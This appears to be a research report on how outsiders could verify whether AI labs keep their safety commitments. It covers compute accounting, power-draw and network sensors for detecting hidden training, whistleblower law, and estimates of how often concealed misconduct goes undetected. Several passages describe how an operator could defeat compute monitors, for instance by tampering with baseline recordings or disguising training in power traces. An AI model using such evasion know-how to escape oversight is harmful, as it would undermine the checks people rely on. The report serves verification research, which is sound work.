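The gap could have many innocent explanations. Engineers run small experiments that nobody bothers to list. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Some chips serve customers or wait for repair. Utilization is particularly uncertain, and if it was 31% instead of 40%, the gap disappears. A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

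A gap of 23% every month is less suspicious than a gap that suddenly appears on one group of chips a few weeks before a launch. In the second case, the reviewer can ask for the job logs of those chips.

Hidden training is much easier to detect with this method than a skipped test. If the hypothetical lab continued training on 2,000 of these chips for three weeks, it would use about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 14% of the month's total, which a reviewer might well notice.

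Tests use far less computation. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to produce a token. If it has 100 billion active parameters and a set of tests requires 10,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, the tests take about 2 × 10^20 operations. All 10,000 chips could do that in less than a minute, using about 0.002% of the month's total. An error of one percentage point in the utilization would be more than a thousand times larger. To find out whether the lab skipped these tests, the reviewer should look for the test jobs in the log after March 24.

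The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows about every chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) separates two questions inspectors must answer: whether they have found all the relevant chips, and whether the operator uses them as declared. Purchase records and power bills can help with the first question. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically difficult and expect that reviewers at the lower assurance levels will have to trust a lab's figures.

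### Verifying training and hardware

Much of the research on checking computers is meant for international agreements, where one country would want to know what another's data centers are doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential plan in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a detailed transcript of the training. Inspectors would then check that the snapshots from a sample of chips fit the transcript. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes this idea in its survey of proposals.

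Several proposals from 2025 describe ways to check what an AI lab's chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of a declared computing job in a data center that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips could issue certificates for the work they did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding up such certificates until they account for a data center's entire capacity.

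These plans need monitoring hardware or software that the operator can't tamper with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the trusted monitoring some chip-based methods rely on does not yet exist. They and others have therefore studied sensors outside the chip.

One such sensor has worked on real equipment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program that looked for differences from this recording detected all 188 periods in which the chip switched between permitted work and hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

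An operator could defeat this sensor before monitoring began by tampering with the recordings that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of these recordings, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He used a small model and didn't test an operator who adapted to the detector.

Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, power readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions, which include rerunning the declared work, the figure falls to 5.9%.

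Results for whole data centers come from simulations so far. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of simulated training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best evasion strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day.

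*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device, not yet built, that would hash all data entering and leaving a data center. An inspector could later pick some hashes and demand the original data. The device would detect the export of results but not the hidden work itself.

Nvidia already has a tool for verifying chip locations that covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can locate chips to within about 20 miles at best, so it can help against smuggling but can't show whether a lab skipped a test.

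*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. This is less ambitious than tracking every chip. Auditors could begin with invoices and job logs, which labs already have. A determined lab could still cheat, but it would have to falsify several kinds of records.

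### Secrecy, cost and security

Labs have good reasons to keep these records private. A competitor could learn from a job log how large the next model is and when training will finish. Raw outputs from a biological-weapons test may be dangerous in themselves. Hashes solve part of the problem, because a lab can share a file's hash now, keep the file private, and prove later that it hasn't changed the file. When the reviewer needs to read something, the lab can limit the request to a few entries, provided the reviewer chooses them.

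Testing a released model costs a few cents or dollars, and a hash chain needs little more than some software and someone to receive the hashes. Network monitoring costs more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and the operator would also have to store all the original data in case an inspector asked for it.

Security is the strongest objection to keeping more records. Every stored checkpoint is another copy of a valuable model that someone could steal, and a central log of all computing jobs would help an intruder find it. The lab can encrypt old checkpoints and keep them offline, but it then has to protect the keys for years. New monitoring equipment may also have security flaws. It is therefore sensible to start with checks that need no extra access to the model, such as sending hashes to an outsider and comparing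 job logs with test reports.

### Decisions that leave no record

A record can be authentic and still omit pressure on the person who signed it. Suppose a member of the release committee thinks the lab should repeat the biological-weapons tests on the final checkpoint. The evening before the vote, a senior manager tells them in the corridor that a delay would lose the company its biggest customer. The next morning, the member signs the approval with a genuine signature and the right date, and every hash matches.

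Nobody falsified anything here, so none of the technical checks would help. Similarly, Zhao points out that a record can show that someone approved an AI agent's action, but not what the person understood at the time.

Pressure can also change a result before anyone writes it down. A tester who expects an argument over a high score may spend one day less trying to improve the model's performance. A risk assessor may choose "low" over "moderate" because the last person who chose "moderate" had to defend it for a week. Neither the test nor the judgment would look unusual in the files.

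A reviewer can look for indirect signs of an unrecorded conversation, such as a risk rating that dropped between two drafts with no new evidence, or a meeting that appears in several calendars but has no minutes. These signs suggest whom to ask, but the reviewer still needs someone who was present to reveal what the manager said.

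## How much do reports from insiders add?

A manager's remark in a corridor leaves no record, but the person who heard it can report it without waiting for a reviewer to ask. In research on fraud, reports like this are among the most common ways hidden misconduct is discovered. Employees at AI labs may have more to lose by reporting.

### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys examiners about their cases every two years. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips exposed 43% of 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories. Internal audits exposed 15%, reviews by managers 13% and external audits 2%. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

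Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. Customers and vendors sent most of the other tips whose source was known. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, so most of the tips must have exposed frauds that the offender had tried to hide.

ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The 43% is therefore the share of solved cases that began with a tip, not the chance that a fraud leads to a tip. The survey doesn't measure how many frauds went undetected. If tips exposed 43 of 1,000 frauds and other methods exposed 57, tips would account for 43% of detections but miss about 96% of the frauds.

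All of ACFE's cases are also frauds against the offender's own employer. A manager usually wants to stop a colleague from stealing, but may have ordered the team to skip a safety test because an earlier launch benefits the company. Some of ACFE's cases are closer to this situation, and they lasted longer. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees. Falsified financial statements lasted 24 months.

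Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases more like a lab's. They examined 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first set off the exposure. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

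Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, journalists 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because some journalists probably had secret help from inside the company.

The two studies suggest that employees expose between a sixth and a quarter of detected frauds. That is more than external auditors find in either study, but other people and methods expose most of them.

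### Why people speak or stay silent

People can report only what they know. Dyck and colleagues found that having inside information raised the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight. At the invented lab, one engineer may know that the biological-weapons tests ended on March 3, while another knows that training continued until March 24. If they haven't read the safety framework closely, they won't know there is anything to report.

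Insiders who do know have good reason to fear reprisal. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower was not individually named. Of those who were named, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and some may be wrong. But the figures also leave out people who kept quiet, and some of them probably expected worse treatment.

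Money can offset some of that risk. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after they accounted for other features of the industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

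The study found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, affected employees. Its data end in 2004, two years after the law passed, so it gives weaker evidence against legal protection than the healthcare comparison gives for rewards.

Under California's AI law, a reward based on fines would give insiders little incentive to report. A reward of 15% to 30% of the maximum $1 million fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, and an engineer at a leading lab may own stock worth far more. The same percentage of a European fine could be much larger. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, and 15% of that is €90 million.

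People also need to believe that a report will change something. In ACFE's cases, organizations fired 75% of the ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. They left 12% of the owners and executives unpunished, compared with 2% of the employees. Someone who suspects a chief executive therefore has some reason to doubt that reporting will help.

Internal reporting systems may help organizations find fraud sooner. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a hotline or similar system and 17 months at those without one. However, better-run organizations are more likely to have hotlines and may find fraud sooner for other reasons. Many people also report outside the formal system, most often to their direct supervisor. If the supervisor is hiding the problem, the report may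 go no further.

### False and self-interested reports

Rewards could also attract people with weak or invented claims. In an earlier version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection "without increasing frivolous suits". One likely reason is that a whistleblower gets a share only if the government recovers money. The result may not apply to AI labs, because an allegation that a lab was careless in arguing that a risk was low would be harder to test than an allegation of false medical billing, which investigators can check against patients' records.

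Neither study can show what share of tips are false. ACFE included only frauds with an identified offender, and Dyck and colleagues removed lawsuits that courts had dismissed.

A reviewer can tolerate many false reports if each is quick to check. Suppose 20 employees each report a problem, four of the reports are true, and each report takes half a day to check. The reviewer would spend ten days and find four departures from policy, or one every two and a half days. By comparison, if three of the lab's 200 release decisions departed from policy, a reviewer checking decisions at random at the same speed would find one about every 33 days on average.

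A colleague who reports the head of testing may want that person's job and still be telling the truth. The reviewer should ask for details that someone else can confirm. Motive matters more when the only evidence is one person's memory of a conversation. Even a truthful person may leave out facts that would explain what happened.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

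In June 2024, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. If he had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, that interview could have cost him his vested equity. The agreement could have kept a departure from policy hidden for longer, even though nobody wrote it with that departure in mind.

That month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because those laws protected reports of lawbreaking and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

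Sayidali and colleagues also describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

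### What California protects

SB 53 makes some reports much safer than they were in 2024. California's general whistleblower law already protected reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework or make a materially misleading statement about it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may now report these violations to the authorities. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, so the law can protect someone who turns out to be wrong.

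A smaller group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law. A court may have to decide who belongs to this group. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticize this threshold as too high, but it doesn't apply to reports that a lab broke its framework.

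The table applies these rules to a few possible reports.

| Report | Would California law protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee tells the attorney general that the lab skipped a test its SB 53 framework requires | Yes | Breaking the framework breaks the law |
| An employee tells the attorney general that the system card gives the wrong checkpoint's scores | Probably | The employee may reasonably believe that the statement is materially misleading |
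| An employee says the lab broke an internal approval rule that its framework leaves out | Probably not | The lab may have broken no law, unless the danger is catastrophic |
| An employee says the lab weakened its framework and then followed the weaker version | Probably not, if the lab published the change and its reasons | The lab followed the framework in force |
| A contractor reports a skipped test | Probably not | The law protects employees, though a long-term contractor might argue that they count as one |
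| An employee tells a journalist about a skipped test | Not explicitly | The law covers reports to authorities and certain people inside the company |

The unapproved GPT-4 test in India would probably fall under the third row, because the approval rule was internal. An employee who disagrees with a lab's convenient reading of its framework is in a better position. If the policy team decides, for example, that three more weeks of training don't make a new model, the employee may still have reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke its promise.

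The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, an employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53, so a lawsuit for damages is probably the bigger deterrent.

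Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors, except any accused in a report, see the reports at least quarterly. The updates may help persuade employees that reporting is worthwhile. But LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who sent a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. If only five people knew about a skipped test, leaving out the sender's name would offer little protection.

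### Federal and European protection

The United States has no single federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Under the bill, workers could take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

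The bill covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if they break no law and fall below California's threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would also protect contractors, who often do safety testing for AI labs.

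Another bill, from October 2026, would protect people who report wrongdoing within the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). It could help an employee who knows that a lab misled customers about its tests.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which LawAI considers important because in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI. But a lab can depart from its own framework without violating the AI Act, so European law may not protect everyone who reports such a departure.

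### What Anthropic promises its staff

A company's own policy can cover departures that the law leaves out. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name, even if the breach doesn't violate SB 53. They can report to at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

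If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decisions on risk together with that officer. The other executive probably works for the chief executive too. For a report about the chief executive, the legal channel is better in one respect, because it excludes accused officers when it shares reports with the leadership.

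Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause may reveal that the clause exists. These commitments address the main complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. But the promise doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so someone might be free to say that Anthropic skipped a test but not to publish the records that prove it.

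Anthropic can change this policy and has often done so. An employee who relies on a promise in the policy, rather than on a law or a contract, risks the company reinterpreting or failing to keep that promise.

### How many people know

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose k people know about a deviation and each would report it with probability s, whatever the others do. By the same arithmetic as discovery sampling, with people in place of records, the chance of at least one report is

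1 − (1 − s)^k

| People who know | Chance of a report if s = 1% | If s = 5% | If s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

These values of s are only illustrations, because nobody has a reliable figure for AI labs. The results depend heavily on s. With 20 people who know, raising s from 1% to 5% increases the chance of a report from 18% to 64%, so even modest improvements in protection could matter. Silence is weak evidence of compliance at these rates. If s is 5% and 20 people know about a skipped test, there is a 36% chance that none of them reports it.

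The formula counts only people who understand that they have seen a departure from policy. Fifty engineers may know that training continued after March 3, but if only five know that the lab never repeated the tests, k is five.

It also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues often don't. They may have the same manager, hold shares in the same company and have signed the same agreement. Suppose there is an even chance that a manager has frightened the whole team into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 people reports falls from 64% to 44%. If all 20 always make the same choice, that chance is 5%.

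People may also leave reporting to someone else, which can make a larger group less likely to produce a report. If five people would each report with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one report is 23%. If each person's probability drops to 1% in a group of 20 because everyone expects a colleague to report, that chance is 18%.

Colleagues can encourage each other to speak up. Someone unwilling to accuse a company alone may sign a letter with 12 others, as employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2024. A first report can also bring out witnesses who had stayed silent, giving the reviewer more accounts to compare. The reviewer still needs to ask whether each witness saw the event, because several people may be repeating the same rumor.

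The person hiding a deviation has some control over both numbers. A head of testing can lower k by keeping the worse scores from a partial rerun within a small group, and lower s by choosing people who are loyal, depend on a work visa or have shares they can't yet sell. If AI agents run the tests and draft the results, fewer employees may need to know. Reducing the group from five people to two, with s still at 5%, would cut the chance of a report from 23% to about 10%.

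## How often does concealed misconduct go undetected?

Nobody knows how often people inside AI labs hide departures from policy, because departures that stay hidden can't be counted. Researchers have faced the same difficulty with corporate fraud, tax evasion and safety violations at nuclear plants, and have found ways to estimate how much goes undetected.

### Two unknowns in one number

Let f be the share of companies that commit some kind of misconduct, d the chance that someone detects it, and c the share of companies that investigators catch. Then

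c = f × d

Investigators can't tell how many companies cheated from the share they catch alone. If they catch 4% of companies, it may be that 4% cheated and none escaped detection, or that 40% cheated and nine in ten of those escaped.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. According to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the US government doesn't measure corporate crime rates the way it measures rates of most other crimes. The paper uses three substitutes: reports of suspicious financial activity, consumers' complaints to a federal agency, and whistleblowers' complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All three increased over about a decade, which could reflect more misconduct or a greater willingness to report it.

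The way out is to find something that changes how hard people look without changing how much misconduct there is. Suppose investigators catch 4% of companies under ordinary scrutiny and 12% of similar companies under intense scrutiny. If both groups cheat at the same rate, then

4% = f × d₁
12% = f × d₂

where d₁ is the detection probability under ordinary scrutiny and d₂ the probability under intense scrutiny. Dividing the first line by the second removes f and leaves d₁/d₂ = 1/3. Since d₂ can't be more than 1, ordinary scrutiny detects at most a third of the misconduct, and at least 12% of companies cheat. If intense scrutiny catches only 60% of the cheats, ordinary detection is 20% and the true rate of cheating is also 20%. The method therefore gives a ceiling for detection and a floor for misconduct.

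### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books they were taking over. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for the next scandal.

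Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated 353 former Andersen clients as the group under intense scrutiny and compared them with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have behaved better in anticipation.

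The researchers use "fraud" to mean alleged fraud, which they measured in four ways. In law, fraud requires a false statement that matters and an intention to deceive, but companies settle these cases before a court rules on intent. Each percentage in the table is the rate of discovered misconduct at the other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients.

| What counted as misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected in normal times |
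|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to past accounts, except for clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases about accounting | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other kinds of deception. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with a competitor, but its accounts contained no accounting violation. Combining the top two rows gives a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

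They then used this detection rate to estimate how common misconduct was. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% for all such fraud, detected or not, with a range from 7% to 14%. The same calculation for accounting violations gives 41%, though many of those may have been inconsequential. The 10% estimate applies a detection rate from accounting cases to lawsuits of all kinds. Using the lawsuits' own rate of 47% would have given about 7%.

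### What could be wrong with the one-third estimate

The comparison fails if Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies to begin with. Andersen's criminal conviction doesn't settle this, because it was for obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and was overturned on appeal. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse.

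Half of those measures count only misconduct that someone had discovered, so they leave out the undetected misconduct that the study is meant to estimate. If Andersen's clients cheated more and Andersen caught less of it, the two groups would have looked the same. The other four are better evidence because they use patterns in a company's accounts to predict manipulation, whether or not anyone has found any.

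The researchers also repeated the comparison for misconduct discovered from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Investigators should have kept finding more misconduct at Andersen's clients if those companies had been unusually dishonest, and should have found less if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway.

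The estimated detection rate for auditor-exposed fraud is unreliable because it depends on 21 cases. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, it rose from 29% to 59% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from complete detection. The estimate from accounting corrections stayed between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region they left out. The one-third figure is therefore most reliable for corrections, but corrections are also the weakest evidence of deliberate concealment.

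Scrutiny of Andersen's clients surely missed some misconduct, and the Enron scandal probably made auditors more careful at other companies too. Both would put the normal detection rate below one-third. But one-third could also be too low, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting a borderline item that another competent auditor would accept. This would make it look as if ordinary auditors had missed more than they had.

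Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model by Anastasia Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Her definition of manipulation is closer to what Dyck and colleagues call accounting violations than to securities fraud, but the gap between 6% and 33% shows how much the estimated detection rate depends on the method.

### Inspectors who find different amounts

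Scandals as large as Enron are rare, but inspectors routinely differ in how likely they are to detect violations. The economist Jonathan Feinstein used these differences in a method called detection-controlled estimation. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) applies the method to more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections. It examines which plants tended to break the rules, how detection rates varied among inspectors, and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants.

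An inspection that finds nothing can mean that there was no violation or that the inspector missed one. If f is now the chance that a plant has a violation and d the chance that this inspector detects it, then

chance of finding nothing = (1 − f) + f × (1 − d) = 1 − f × d

The model lets f depend on the plant and d depend on the inspector. If one inspector finds violations on 30% of visits and another on 15% of visits to similar plants, the second is catching at most half of the violations. Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, since an inspector may find one that a colleague missed earlier.

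The plants have to be similar. If the commission sends its best inspectors to its worst plants, part of the apparent difference between inspectors is due to the plants.

Later evidence suggests that who inspects a plant still matters. Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nuclear Power Plants* cites a 2013 Associated Press report that plants in the West had more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as plants in the Southeast from 2000 to 2012. The figures came from a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that the region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most such findings. Western plants may have been worse, but commission officials and industry representatives suspected that staff also identified and handled problems differently from region to region. Serious findings varied less between regions,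 perhaps because inspectors have less discretion over them.

Restaurant inspections show a similar effect on a smaller scale. Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* (2014) found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had been there before. If the restaurants were equally clean, the returning inspectors caught at most 79% of the violations. Their *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* found that inspectors detected 11% more violations when Florida gave them a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations.

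Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, estimated that the average American tax examiner found about half of the unreported income in the returns they audited. He used 2,267 audited returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, and the result was similar in both years. Some examiners found evasion in about a quarter of their cases and others in more than 90%, and his estimate accounts for differences between the taxpayers.

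The estimates behind that average vary by seniority and year. In 1982, senior examiners found an estimated 37% of unreported income and junior examiners found 50%. In 1985, the order reversed, with senior examiners finding an estimated 52% and junior examiners 34%. Senior staff may have improved, as Feinstein suggests, but such a large change in three years is also a reason to doubt the model's precision.

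Feinstein urged caution about the absolute rates. Comparing examiners mainly shows how good they are relative to each other. If every examiner's detection rate were halved and the amount of evasion doubled, the audit results could look much the same. To distinguish these possibilities, the model relies on assumptions about how evasion and detection vary. It also assumes that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen.

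### What companies know and the public doesn't

Companies sometimes find misconduct and keep it private. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School obtained the internal records of three large American companies under a nondisclosure agreement. In *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (2019), Soltes reports that each company confirmed more than two cases of misconduct a week, on average.

The three companies had about 96,000 employees each. In 2017 they confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct per company, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. Of these, 18 were bribery, 16 were financial reporting or accounting fraud, and 94 were other misconduct, such as environmental violations. The broadest public database of violations had an average of two per company for that year, and none of the three companies appeared in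 the federal enforcement or securities lawsuit records that Soltes checked.

The three companies that agreed to share their records may not be typical, so Soltes compared those records with data from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of companies. NAVEX's clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, or 1,344 a year for a company of 96,000. About 18.5% of reports concerned corporate misconduct of the relevant kinds, and companies confirmed half of all reports they investigated. This gives about 124 confirmed cases a year, close to 128.

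The match supports the internal count, but it doesn't show that the public should have learned of every case. A company can record one employee's small bribe as a case, while a single public penalty may cover years of conduct by hundreds of people. Some of the 2017 cases may also have become public later.

Regulators' public reports can also leave out known problems. In 1993, a group opposed to nuclear power compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) public reports with secret ones by an industry institute that inspected the same plants. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings the institute had identified, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC's inspectors had access to the institute's findings, so the NRC probably chose to leave out at least some of the missing shortcomings.

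### Why these rates aren't interchangeable

| Study | Share of what? | Who has to find or record it? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Alleged misconduct at large public companies | Anyone, within about two years | About a third, probably less |
| Feinstein, on taxes | Unreported income on audited returns | The examiner who audits the return | About half |
| Soltes | Cases that companies have already confirmed | A public database of violations | About 1.6% |

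Suppose the invented lab skipped its biological-weapons tests on the final checkpoint. Of these estimates, the one-third figure is closest to the chance that the omission is discovered by any route. Feinstein's estimate of one half is closer to the chance that a reviewer who opens the right record notices the problem. Soltes's 1.6% is closest to the chance that the public learns of a breach that the lab has already confirmed internally.

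Multiplying the three figures would give about 0.3%, but the result would be meaningless because it would count the same obstacles more than once. The one-third figure already depends on companies' internal discoveries, auditors' skill and decisions to disclose.

The share of unreported income that tax examiners find also differs from the share of evaders they catch. An examiner who finds half of the unreported income on every return catches every evader, while one who finds all of it on half the returns misses half the evaders, even though both may recover the same amount. With a skipped safety test, finding part of the problem may be enough, because a reviewer who notices one missing result can ask for the rest.

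### Would an AI lab be easier or harder to catch?

A lab's digital records could make misconduct easier to detect than ordinary corporate fraud. A test leaves logs and output files unless someone removes them, and reviewers can search those files years later, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. Many employees also care about safety for its own sake and may recognize that a skipped test is serious, whereas an accountant at another company would see only a missed procedure.

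Public attention is another advantage. Since July 2026, state and federal investigators, journalists and watchdogs have all been looking for problems at the leading labs, somewhat as they did at Andersen's clients after Enron. But Andersen's clients also got new auditors who could examine their books, while most of the people now watching AI labs can read only what the labs publish.

AI labs are ordinarily more secretive about their work than public companies are about their accounts, which follow common rules and are audited by an outside firm every year. Dyck and colleagues report that after a large fall in a company's share price, law firms automatically search its financial reports for false statements, because a successful lawsuit pays well. Nobody earns comparable fees by searching system cards, and a skipped test may not affect revenue in a way that would prompt anyone to look.

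Departures from vague promises are also harder to recognize than breaches of detailed accounting rules, and few people have the expertise or time to look for them. Accounting fraud usually requires new false entries every quarter, which gives auditors repeated chances to notice it. But a lab has to skip a test only once, and within months it may have replaced the model and moved the team to the next one.

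A detection rate of one-third is probably too optimistic for a deliberate, one-time departure that the lab never disclosed. The estimate comes from companies with mandatory yearly audits, and it is best supported for accounting corrections, which people may not have tried hard to hide. Detection could still be much better at a lab with complete logs and a reviewer who has full access to them. None of the studies justifies a specific lower estimate for AI labs.

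### Why the labs' own record can't supply the rate

There are too few labs to repeat the Andersen comparison. Suppose investigators closely examine three of six labs and find departures at two of them, while ordinary reviews find a departure at one of the other three. Comparing the two rates would suggest that ordinary reviews detect at most half of departures. But even if the extra scrutiny made no difference, at least two of the three discoveries would fall in the closely examined group half the time by chance.

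Counting releases instead of labs increases the sample size but adds less information than it appears to, because ten releases by one lab may share the same head of testing, habits and gap in the logs. Even with more than 2,700 separate companies, Dyck and colleagues got a range from 24% to 45%.

The comparison also needs a group that did not receive the extra scrutiny. The incidents of July 2026 drew attention to every leading lab at about the same time, and the labs changed their testing in response. A later fall in reported incidents could mean safer practices, better concealment or both.

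### Data that would make an estimate possible

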